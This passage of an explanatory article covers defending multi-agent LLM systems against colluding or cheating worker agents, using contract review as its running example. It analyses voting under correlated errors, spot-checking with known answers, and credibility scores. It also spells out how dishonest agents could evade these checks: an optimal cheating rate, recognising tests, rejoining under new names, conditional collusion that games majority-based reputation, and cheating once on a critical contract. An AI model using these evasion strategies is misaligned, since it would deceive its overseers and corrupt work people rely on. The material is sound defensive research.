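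These corrupt agents were weak opponents, however. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues measured how each contribution changed a reference model's odds of the right answer over the planted one. Honest contributions raised the log of those odds by 0.35 on average, while corrupt ones lowered it by only 0.05, so two honest agents easily outweighed three corrupt ones. The corrupt agents had a hint to follow but no plan for answering objections. A colluder that read an honest correction could invent a reason to dismiss it, and Liu and colleagues leave such adaptive behaviour to future work. The approach is most promising when an honest agent can add something the others can verify, such as the exact wording of a clause.

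### Mistakes that voters share without intent

The table of colluders' chances also applies to honest mistakes, as long as the workers make them independently. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, nine workers produce a wrong majority at most 2.0% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem generalises this. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right.

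The correlation between two workers' errors, r, determines how much of that protection remains. Their errors on the same contract are independent when r = 0 and always occur together when r = 1. If each worker is wrong 10% of the time and r = 0.5, then when one is wrong, another is also wrong with probability 0.55 instead of 0.10.

A standard way to express the loss is the effective number of independent voters. If each of n workers is right with probability p, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)/n when their errors are independent. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The result is the same as the variance for a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

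n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine agents with r = 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent voters. Adding more agents barely helps, because the number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/r, or 2 here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for converting this number into the accuracy of a vote. For nine agents that are each right 80% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls from about 98% with independent errors to about 84% with r = 0.5, which is only slightly better than asking one agent.

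Correlation also limits how accurate voting can be. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of a question, that makes all the voters more likely to be wrong at once. By their formula, if each voter is right 80% of the time and this factor accounts for half of the variation, the majority is wrong on at least 11.7% of questions, however many voters there are.

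Asking one model many times runs into the same problem. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the repeated answers are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. As the number of answers grows, the vote converges on whatever the model says most often. Repetition corrects occasional slips, but if a model usually overlooks annexes, most of a hundred readings will overlook them too, and the vote will be wrong.

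### The experiment with 27 programs

N-version programming, a software engineering method that dates from 1978, has several teams write the same program independently and takes a vote on the outputs. The Airbus A310 used a version of this method in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently, but nobody had properly tested whether they did.

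*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

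The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

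Knight and Leveson had suspected this because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were strikingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They advised only that the method be used with care and that any estimate of its reliability include shared errors.

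The other obstacle to N-version programming was cost, since n versions cost about n times as much as one. Language models have removed much of that cost, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes people again generating many versions of the same program. This again raises the question of whether the versions fail independently, and the models writing them may have even more in common than students who took similar courses.

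### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

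An effect this large undermines the main reason to trust a vote, which is that two agents rarely give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger effect on legal questions, where an average of 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often didn't select it. Wrong answers are more likely to match on multiple-choice questions than when agents must give a number of days and a quotation, but several agents reading a contract can still wrongly answer "no such clause".

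Several other studies measure r directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

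Some of those "errors" are open to dispute, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and the annotators disagreed on many items. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 voters on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 93% of the time and was worth 1.99 voters. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly.

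Newer models show no improvement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent voters. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

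Shared errors also weaken review by a second agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was particularly strong for models from the same company as the grader.

### Whether mixing models helps

Choosing workers from different makers reduces shared errors less than we might expect, because models from different companies have much in common. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, the average rate of matching errors was 42%, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Sharing a company raised the rate by only 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they differed in maker and architecture. An operator who picks the best model from each company is therefore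 choosing models that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Kohli's panel shows the same pattern. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number of voters from 2.18 to 1.93.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of voters from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were individually right only about two thirds of the time, and their votes had the same weight as those of the leading models. On one dataset, the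 mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Adding more independent voters therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

Some evidence favours mixing models. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares a group of different models with the same procedure run entirely on the group's best model, and attributes the improvement in accuracy to the variety of models, not to the extra computation. The procedure runs over several rounds in which agents can learn from each other, so a useful idea from one model can spread, whereas in a single vote the majority would outvote it.

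Votes can also be weighted. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of related models a single vote, after finding that one family held 5 of the 17 votes in a group of models that interpret images. This prevents a popular model from winning just because many workers run on it, but it can't remove errors that different families share. Kohli tested established methods that give more weight to accurate voters, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

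Agents that run on different models can still make the same mistakes if they read the same flawed material. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek to decide the outcomes of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A vote among three such models would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but the errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, and the vote was less accurate than that. The paper attributes many of the shared failures to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence. Similarly, if a scanned contract is missing its annex, agents from nine different companies will all fail to find a clause in that annex. Getting a second copy of the contract from the supplier would help more than adding another agent.

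Checks that work differently are likely to be more independent than another model. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, recommends combining language-model reviewers with human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. For the contracts, a simple program could search for phrases such as "change of control" and flag any contract where it finds one but every worker marked "no such clause". The program would miss unusual wording, but its mistakes would be largely unrelated to the workers' mistakes.

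An orchestrator can't estimate r from the votes alone, because agreement on a right answer looks the same as agreement on a wrong one. It also needs a sample of contracts whose answers it already knows. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of voters settled after about 200 items. However, Hossain and colleagues show that when only some of the voters share a fault, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A few colluders in a large pool could have this effect, so the orchestrator also needs to check each worker's performance on the known contracts.

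## Spot-checking: testing agents at random against known answers

An orchestrator can also catch dishonest workers by mixing a few contracts with known answers into each worker's ordinary assignments and comparing the replies with those answers. Unlike voting, a spot check tests each worker separately, so a colluder gains nothing from partners who repeat its answer.

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes spot-checking for volunteer computing. Each task the orchestrator hands out is a test with probability q, and the workers don't know which tasks are tests. When a worker fails a test, the orchestrator permanently removes it, discards all its previous answers, and assigns those tasks to other workers.

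Much of the protection comes from discarding a caught worker's earlier answers. With q = 0.1, a worker that cheats on every contract processes nine real ones, on average, before its first test. If the orchestrator only removed the worker, those nine wrong answers would stay in the results. But discarding earlier answers means that no answer is final until the whole job ends. That is acceptable for a contract review, but not for agents whose work takes effect at once, such as an agent that sends termination notices to suppliers.

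Spot-checking adds much less work than voting. If a fraction q of tasks are tests, the slowdown is 1/(1 − q). With one test in ten tasks, the slowdown is 1.11, so 1,000 contracts take about 1,111 assignments. Voting requires at least two workers per contract, or 2,000 assignments.

### The best strategy for a cheat

A dishonest worker fails on a given task only if the task is a test and the worker cheats on it, which happens with probability qs. It therefore gets through n tasks with probability (1 − qs)^n. Its answers count only if it gets through all of them, so the average share of its work that ends up as accepted wrong answers is

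s(1 − qs)^n.

Cheating more often raises s but lowers the worker's chance of surviving. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 1 − qs = nqs, so the best rate for the cheat is

s = 1/(q(n + 1)), or about 1/(qn).

At this rate, the worker survives with probability (n/(n + 1))^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. About 1/(qne) of its work then becomes accepted wrong answers. Multiplying by f gives the contribution of all dishonest workers. Dividing by 1 − f allows for the removals, because the accepted answers come only from the workers that are left, and these include all the honest ones. The error rate is therefore at most

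(1/(qne)) × f/(1 − f).

Suppose 20% of the workers in a large pool are dishonest, q is 0.1, and each worker receives 50 tasks, about five of which are tests. The table shows the results for different rates of cheating.

| Cheating rate s | Chance of surviving 50 tasks | Error rate without checks | Error rate with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 2% | 1.3% |
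| 0.2 | 36% | 4% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |

Dishonest workers do best by cheating on about one task in five. The formula limits the error rate to 1.8%, and the exact figure is slightly lower because some dishonest workers also survive and add to the number of accepted answers. At this rate of cheating, redoing the discarded work raises the slowdown from 1.11 to roughly 1.17.

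A cheating worker does best by giving about 1/q wrong answers over the whole job, or ten in this example, however long the job is. Allowing for the risk of losing them all, an average of about 1/(qe) = 3.7 survive. This number doesn't grow with the length of the job, so with 500 tasks per worker the limit on the error rate falls to 0.18%.

But the error rate falls only in proportion to the number of tasks, so reaching 1 in 100,000 would take about 92,000 tasks per worker. Sarmenta finds that spot checks beat voting when an error rate of around 1% is acceptable and more than about 5% of the workers are dishonest. For stricter targets, he combines the two methods using credibility scores, which the next section explains.

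### Workers that return under new names

A removed worker has much less to lose if it can rejoin under a new name. Sarmenta considers a worker that does l tasks, leaves before the orchestrator catches it, and rejoins this way. The error rate is then limited only to about f/(ql). This limit doesn't depend on the length of the whole job, so a longer job no longer lowers it.

The next table uses the same f = 0.2 and q = 0.1. It assumes that a worker knows when it has failed a test and rejoins immediately.

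| Tasks under each name | Limit f/(ql) | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 12% |
| 25 | 8% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 4% | 3.6% |

At ten tasks per name, the limit equals f, so it guarantees nothing. The actual error rate is somewhat lower because some workers fail a test before they leave. With a new name for every task, a worker that fails a test loses only that one answer, and the checks have almost no effect. Even workers that stay for all 50 tasks unless caught do more than twice the damage they could do under permanent exclusion. They also cheat much more often, on about three tasks in four, because when they fail a test they lose their earlier answers but not their place in the pool.

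The dishonest fraction can also stay at f when the orchestrator starts all the workers itself, because a new copy of the same model may well behave like the worker that was removed.

The orchestrator can make new names less useful by admitting new workers only when the next job starts. It can also keep giving tasks to a caught worker, without revealing that it was caught, and ignore its answers. Sarmenta expects this to lower the limit to about f/(qle), or 7.4% at ten tasks per name, but he did not analyse it rigorously. Keeping caught workers busy also means paying for unused work, which matters more with language models than with volunteers' home computers.

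### When colluders outnumber honest workers

With f = 0.7, colluders would win 78% of three-worker votes, and they would win even more often if more workers voted. Spot checks still work because colluders can't change the known answer, however many of them there are. In Sarmenta's simulation of 200 workers sharing 10,000 tasks, with q = 0.1 and 70% of the workers dishonest, the error rate stayed at about 4.5% or below.

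The formula for 50 tasks per worker would have allowed 17%. The simulated result was better because removing dishonest workers left more tasks for everyone else. Each remaining worker therefore took more tests, and the dishonest ones were more likely to fail one. The job also took longer, since a minority of the original workers had to finish it.

Catching conditional colluders requires a different kind of test, because they cheat only when they have a majority. If the orchestrator gives real contracts to three workers but each test to only one, a conditional colluder will answer every test correctly. The orchestrator can prevent this by sending each test to three workers, so that colluders in the majority can't tell it from a real vote.

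*Collusion-Resistant Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Watanabe, Fukushi and Horiguchi, 2009) presents a spot-checking method designed to counter colluders who defeat voting. The method estimates how often workers cheat and removes wrong results as the job proceeds. In simulations, it improved performance by up to 30% at the same level of correctness.

### Tests that workers recognise

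A worker that can recognise tests will answer them correctly and cheat on everything else. If it recognises each test with probability d, the rate of checks that can still catch it falls from q to q(1 − d). In the example with 50 tasks, recognising half of the tests doubles the worst error rate to 3.3%. Workers that recognise nine tests in ten can cheat on every task they don't recognise as a test, which gives an error rate of 13%.

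Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Sabotage-Tolerance in Volunteer Computing Systems*, point out that creating tests that workers could not recognise was still an unsolved problem, and that the usual guarantees fail without such tests. Their correction, imperfect checking, accounts for dishonest workers who may have passed a test because they recognised it. Under a related formula in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* (Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, 2012), if each check misses a wrong answer with a small probability ε, passing k checks is worth about as much as passing k(1 − ε) perfect ones. By similar reasoning, if workers recognise half of the tests, passing ten is worth only about as much as passing five that they cannot recognise.

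This correction keeps the orchestrator from trusting workers too much, but it doesn't catch more cheats. The orchestrator also has to know, or assume, how often workers recognise a test. Current language models can often tell a test from real use, so it would be unwise to assume a low rate.

Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, also use ordinary votes to check the workers who take part in them, so colluders have no separate test to recognise. But if colluders win a vote, the honest workers fail the check, so this version loses the main advantage of testing against known answers.

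The most convincing tests come from real work. Staab suggests using questions that the orchestrator can already answer. In the contract pool, these could be contracts that a trusted lawyer has read. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which is about people who label data, adds that planted questions should have the same format as the rest. Otherwise, annotators can recognize them and make an effort only on those.

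The orchestrator can also make test items by altering real material. *DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge who were checking claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers changed genuine sentences to introduce the kinds of mistakes that models make, then had a language model and a person confirm that each altered claim was wrong. The altered claims, plus some known to be correct, made up 25% of the items the specialists checked. A similar test for the contract pool could change a notice period from 60 to 90 days throughout a real contract.

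The tests also need plenty of contracts that contain the clause, because a worker that reads nothing and always reports "no such clause" will pass every test in which that is the correct answer.

Even a realistic test stops working once colluders know about it. If ordinary contracts go to one worker each but the orchestrator gives the same planted contract to several, colluders can compare their assignments, identify the planted one and remember the right answer for next time. *ProbeID* (2026) measured how much secrecy matters when checking tools that language-model agents use, such as search services or calculators. A counterfeit tool may give the right output for most inputs and a false one for the rest. If its makers know which inputs the checker will use, they can make the tool answer those correctly, and adding more checks of the same kind won't expose it.

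Choosing the inputs secretly from a larger collection exposes a counterfeit. If the counterfeit is right on a fraction ρ of inputs, m random checks detect it with probability 1 − ρ^m. If it is right 90% of the time, 20 checks detect it with probability 88% and 50 checks with probability 99.5%.

*ProbeID* also tried the method with an agent on 16 tasks. Without checks, tools that had turned malicious corrupted 93 of 1,476 calls whose correct outputs were known, and affected 15 tasks. With up to 512 checks of each tool, they corrupted 20 of 1,159 calls and affected nine tasks, while the system refused another 102 calls. The method works only if the genuine tool always gives the same output for the same input. A worker that answers in ordinary language doesn't do that, so a contract test has to compare only the notice period and the quoted clause.

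Choosing what to check after the worker has answered avoids recognisable tests altogether. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this approach for language models that run on strangers' computers. Each computer must first commit to its results, so that it can't change them later without detection. An unpredictable random draw then selects which parts to examine. In the contract pool, the orchestrator could wait for the answers, then have a trusted reader reread a random tenth of the contracts. Every contract would be real, so the worker would have no test to recognise, but the trusted reader would need to do new work for every check.

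### Wrong answer keys and honest mistakes

Removing a worker after a single failed test makes sense only if honest workers almost never fail. Ordinary computers come close, although a power fluctuation can occasionally cause a wrong result. Language-model agents make many more mistakes. Suppose honest workers misread one contract in ten. With 50 tasks each and q = 0.1, the orchestrator would remove 39% of them. It would remove 76% of workers that make the same mistakes and also cheat on one task in five.

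Waiting for a second failure would reduce losses among honest workers to 9%, but the orchestrator would then catch only 41% of the cheats. To tell the two groups apart more reliably, it needs more tests and a running record of each worker's results.

An incorrect answer key causes the same problem, because a worker that reads the contract correctly fails the test. This is particularly harmful when the key repeats a mistake made by the workers' shared model. Suppose an earlier vote accepted "no such clause" for a contract whose annex everyone overlooked. An orchestrator that used that answer as a key would remove the first worker to find the clause. Staab warns that previously accepted answers may be wrong, and that the calculations have to allow for this if the orchestrator uses them as tests.

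The orchestrator can use test results to estimate how many real answers are wrong, instead of treating a failure as proof of dishonesty. Staab mixes tests with a set of real questions and counts the wrong answers to the tests. If workers can't tell the two apart, they are as likely to answer a real question wrongly as a test. The orchestrator accepts the real answers only if the estimated number of errors is low enough.

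Staab considers a case with ten test questions and ten real ones, and starts by assuming that every possible number of errors is equally likely. If all ten test answers are right, there is a 91% probability that at most two of the real answers are wrong, but only a 52% probability that none are. A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the work contains no mistakes.

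A spot check that misses most cheating can still be useful if it never flags honest work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random checks of companies that sell access to a language model, to catch those that secretly run something cheaper than the customer paid for. Suppose a company cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects a false response only 1% of the time. About 3,000 checks would catch the company with 95% probability, compared with 29 if the check detected every false response.

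The required number doesn't depend on how many requests the company handles, so 3,000 checks are a negligible addition for a service with billions of requests but impossible in a review of 1,000 contracts. The calculation also assumes that the check never accuses an honest company. If it did so even once in 1,000 checks, any honest company would probably be accused at least once in 3,000.

### Work without a known answer

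Tasks without an agreed answer, such as judging how risky a contract is, can't serve as tests. As *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* explains, annotators may have very different opinions on such questions, so a failed test is weak evidence that someone didn't make an effort.

If the orchestrator asks workers for both notice periods and risk judgments but tests only the notice periods, a worker could read carefully for the notice periods and invent the risk judgments. Spot checks estimate how often workers cheat on tasks that resemble the tests, so the estimate doesn't cover tasks that workers can identify as untestable.

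Breaking a judgement into smaller questions can make it easier to check. The orchestrator might ask which clauses support a risk rating, what they say and which dates they mention, then check those details. This would catch a worker that hadn't read the contract, but not a colluder that quoted every clause accurately and gave a misleading rating.

### When one cheat is enough

The limit of 1.8% is an average over all accepted answers, and some answers matter far more than others. Suppose a colluder wants to hide the termination clause in the contract of the buyer's most important supplier. It can work honestly on everything else and cheat only on that contract. If the orchestrator checks a random tenth of submitted answers, it will miss the cheat 90% of the time. Planted tests will always miss it, because the only contract the colluder cheats on is a real one.

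A longer job gives no protection against this strategy. One wrong answer becomes a smaller share of the total but does the same harm.

The orchestrator therefore needs to check the most important answers every time. If 20 of the 1,000 contracts could ruin the purchase, having a trusted reader reread all 20 would increase the work by only 2%. Random checks could continue for the rest. This works when the orchestrator knows in advance which contracts are important. If a forgotten contract with a small supplier turns out to be crucial, it will have received no special attention. (A large enough penalty can also discourage a worker from risking even one cheat, as the section on incentives discusses.)

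### Choosing how many checks to make

More tests catch more cheats, but each test takes time that a worker could have spent on a real task. Staab weighs the burden of a test against the harm of misjudging how many answers are wrong. In his example with ten real questions, no tests are worthwhile if being off by one wrong answer is as bad as running one test. If it is five times as bad, four tests are best, and if it is ten times as bad, eight are. The best number also depends on how many workers might be dishonest.

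When an orchestrator combines tests with voting, more tests can save time. Watanabe, Fukushi and Horiguchi (2008) looked for the rate of testing that finishes a job fastest in *Optimal spot-checking to minimize the computation time in volunteer computing*. Testing workers more often gives the orchestrator more reason to trust those that pass, so it needs fewer workers to repeat each task. Beyond a certain rate, the extra tests take more time than they save.

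The orchestrator also has to decide whether to check workers less often once they have proved reliable. Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Spot-Checking for Delayed Attack on Desktop Grid Systems*, study workers that answer correctly at first and begin cheating later. If q stays constant and exclusion is permanent, a worker gains nothing by waiting, because failing a test at any point voids its earlier answers. Delayed cheating becomes effective when the orchestrator relaxes its checks or accepts answers as final before the job ends.

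In *Optimization of dynamic spot-checking for collusion tolerance in grid computing*, Levitin, Xing and colleagues (2018) aim to minimise the chance that a group of colluding workers gets a wrong answer accepted, while keeping the expected number of assignments within a limit. The orchestrator chooses how many tests to use, how many workers receive each test, and how many workers then vote on the real task.

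For example, suppose the orchestrator can make nine assignments for one contract in a large pool where 20% of the workers collude. If it uses all nine for a vote, colluders who always cheat win 2.0% of the time. It could instead give six workers a different test each and choose three voters from those that pass. Colluders can't tell the tests from the real contract, so they must cheat on both at the same rate. They do best by cheating about 40% of the time, which gets a wrong answer accepted 1.9% of the time.

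For a single contract, the tests are therefore hardly better than a larger vote. They become more valuable with more contracts, because the orchestrator can reuse what it has learned about the six workers, whereas each new vote of nine requires another nine assignments.

Giving all six workers the same test would make the result worse. The colluders could agree on whether to cheat, so they would all pass or all fail. They would do best by cheating half the time, which would get a wrong answer accepted 2.6% of the time. Shared tests are still necessary against conditional colluders, who would answer correctly if the orchestrator tested them alone. The best number of workers per test therefore depends on which strategy the colluders use.

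Levitin and colleagues assume that the colluders choose the most harmful strategy and that the orchestrator doesn't know how many there are. A 2017 version of the method fixed the number of workers per test and the size of the final vote in advance. The 2018 version adjusts both according to how many colluders the tests have found so far, and it did significantly better in the team's calculated examples.

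## Credibility scores and reputation

A worker that has passed twenty spot checks is safer to rely on for a single answer than a new one. An orchestrator can therefore keep a credibility score for each worker, accept answers from proven workers immediately, and use repeat assignments to check the others. But dishonest workers may try to manipulate their scores.

### The credibility threshold

Sarmenta bases the threshold for accepting an answer on the error rate that the orchestrator can tolerate. If that rate is 1%, the orchestrator accepts an answer only when the estimated probability that it is correct reaches 99%. Until then, it gives the task to another worker or waits for the workers who answered to pass more checks. If the estimates are accurate, on average no more than 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

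To estimate a worker's credibility, the orchestrator has to assume an upper limit for f. A worker that nobody has checked has credibility 1 − f. A worker that cheats at rate s passes about 1/s checks before it fails one, so k passed checks suggest a cheating rate of about 1/k. If caught workers can return under new names, Sarmenta therefore sets the credibility at

1 − f/k.

With permanent exclusion, he uses 1 − (f/(1 − f)) × 1/(ke), which follows from the same reasoning as the spot-check limit and gives higher values. For f = 0.2:

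| Checks passed | Credibility if workers can return | Credibility with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The orchestrator then groups matching answers to a task. The probability that a group is right is the product of its workers' credibilities, and the probability that it is wrong is the product of their chances of being wrong. At most one group can be right. A group's credibility is the probability that it is right and all the others are wrong, divided by the total probability of all possible cases, including the one where every group is wrong.

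Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and every worker has passed six checks, so each has a credibility of 0.967. The first worker reports a notice period of 60 days. That isn't enough, so the orchestrator asks a second. If the second also reports 60, the credibility of that answer is

0.967² / (0.967² + 0.033²) = 0.999,

and the orchestrator accepts it. If the second reports 90, both answers have a credibility of 0.492, with the remaining 0.017 for the possibility that both are wrong, and the orchestrator has to keep asking.

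| Answers so far | Credibility of "60" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.967 | ask again |
| 60, 60 | 0.999 | accept |
| 60, 90 | 0.492 | ask again |
| 60, 90, 60 | 0.966 | ask again |
| 60, 90, 60, 60 | 0.999 | accept |

If a worker had already passed 20 checks, its answer alone would have been enough to decide the contract. The number of votes needed therefore depends on the workers' records and on how much they disagree.

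Without spot checks, all workers have credibility 1 − f, and the rule becomes a vote in which the winning answer needs a fixed lead. If f = 0.2 and all wrong answers match, a lead of three votes gives a credibility of 0.985 and a lead of four gives 0.996. Only the lead matters, so a vote of seven to three gives the same credibility as a vote of four to none.

Multiplying the credibilities assumes that workers' errors are independent. If the two workers who both answered 60 days always cheat together, the second answer adds no information and the credibility stays at 0.967. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it rises only to 0.982, still below the threshold. Sarmenta lists colluders who agree on when to cheat as a problem for later research.

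His formulas also assume that honest workers never make mistakes, so the orchestrator would give too high a score to a language-model agent that had passed twenty checks but still misreads one contract in ten. Scores for such agents need to be able to fall and recover.

### Weighting agents by their contribution

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, keep such a score for each agent. It starts at 0.5. After the team answers a question, a judge gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1. The system also calculates a contribution score c, which measures how much each agent influenced that answer. The update rule is

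new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r),

where η is a learning rate that controls how fast scores change. Suppose η = 0.1 and the team gives a completely wrong answer, so r = −1. A colluder that contributed 0.6 drops from 0.5 to 0.47, while an honest agent that was mostly ignored and contributed 0.1 drops only to 0.495. It would take twelve such failures to halve the colluder's score, so this kind of scoring offers little protection against an agent that cheats once.

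If the agents work separately, the system can measure each one's contribution with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others. If the agents talk to each other, removing one could change what the rest say, so a language-model judge reads the conversation and estimates each agent's influence instead. The agents never see these estimates. For the next question, a trusted coordinator model receives the scores along with the answers. In the version without conversation, the system converts the answers to vectors, averages them weighted by credibility, and picks the answer closest to that average.

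In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small models and the judge was GPT-4o mini. Giving the coordinator credibility scores raised a Qwen2.5 7B team's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. A Llama 3.2 3B team that passed messages along a chain ordered by credibility went from 23% to 43%. Nearly every combination of model, task and team structure improved, although one Mistral team lost 7 points on research questions.

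It is less clear whether this amounts to withstanding a dishonest majority. On university-level mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed around 31% with one to four adversaries among the five agents, while the coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%. But these questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. On the school mathematics problems, a plain majority vote beat credibility scoring, even though most of the voters were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer after talking to the others, which an unconditional colluder wouldn't do.

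The method can work despite a corrupt majority only because the judge adds information that doesn't come from the votes, so it depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut the Qwen team's accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. GPT-4o mini was also a poor judge of code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores was right at most 16% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a better judge is available, it may make more sense to give it the task directly. In the contract review, a judge that read every contract would repeat the whole job. An orchestrator could instead update the scores only on contracts whose answers it already knows.

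*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) does not use a central judge. Instead, each agent has a small model, trained on examples of good and misleading arguments, that scores every message in a debate. In each round, the agent adds the k lowest-scoring participants to its own blacklist and ignores them from then on. The results are weaker than the near-100% detection claimed in the abstract. With three malicious agents among eight, the system classified between 85.9% and 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the question set, and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the honest ones. By the third round, debates under attack reached 83% to 94% accuracy, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack.

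This rule inevitably produces some false accusations, because every round has k lowest scores even when all the agents are honest. Feng and Pan argue that colluders gain little because the model scores each contribution separately, but they didn't test colluders that adapt to the scoring.

### When the majority sets the scores

An orchestrator with no judge and no answer key might raise a worker's score when it agrees with the majority and lower it when it dissents. This works against unconditional colluders as long as they usually lose the vote. In the pool of ten with three colluders and three workers per vote, an unconditional colluder would be outvoted 58% of the time and an honest worker only 8%, so their scores would soon diverge.

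Conditional colluders reverse the result because they never dissent, while honest workers still lose 8% of their votes. All three colluders therefore end up with better records than any of the seven honest workers. If the orchestrator weights votes by these records, the colluders start winning votes in which they are outnumbered.

When a majority of workers collude, the honest ones lose their influence much faster. Suppose six of the ten workers collude, all ten vote on every contract, and everyone starts with a weight of 1. Agreeing with the winning answer raises a worker's weight by 10%, and dissenting lowers it by 10%. After ten contracts, each colluder has a weight of 2.59 and each honest worker has 0.35. If five of the colluders then left, the remaining one would still outvote all four honest workers.

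For this reason, Sarmenta warns against checking workers by plain majority vote. In his version, a vote counts as a check only once an answer has reached the credibility threshold. The orchestrator then credits each worker who gave that answer with a passed check and removes those who gave a different one. Ordinary spot checks have to come first, so that workers have earned some credibility before their votes can get anyone removed. The threshold calculation still assumes independent workers, so the orchestrator also needs to continue the spot checks, which a colluding majority cannot influence.

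### Building trust before cheating

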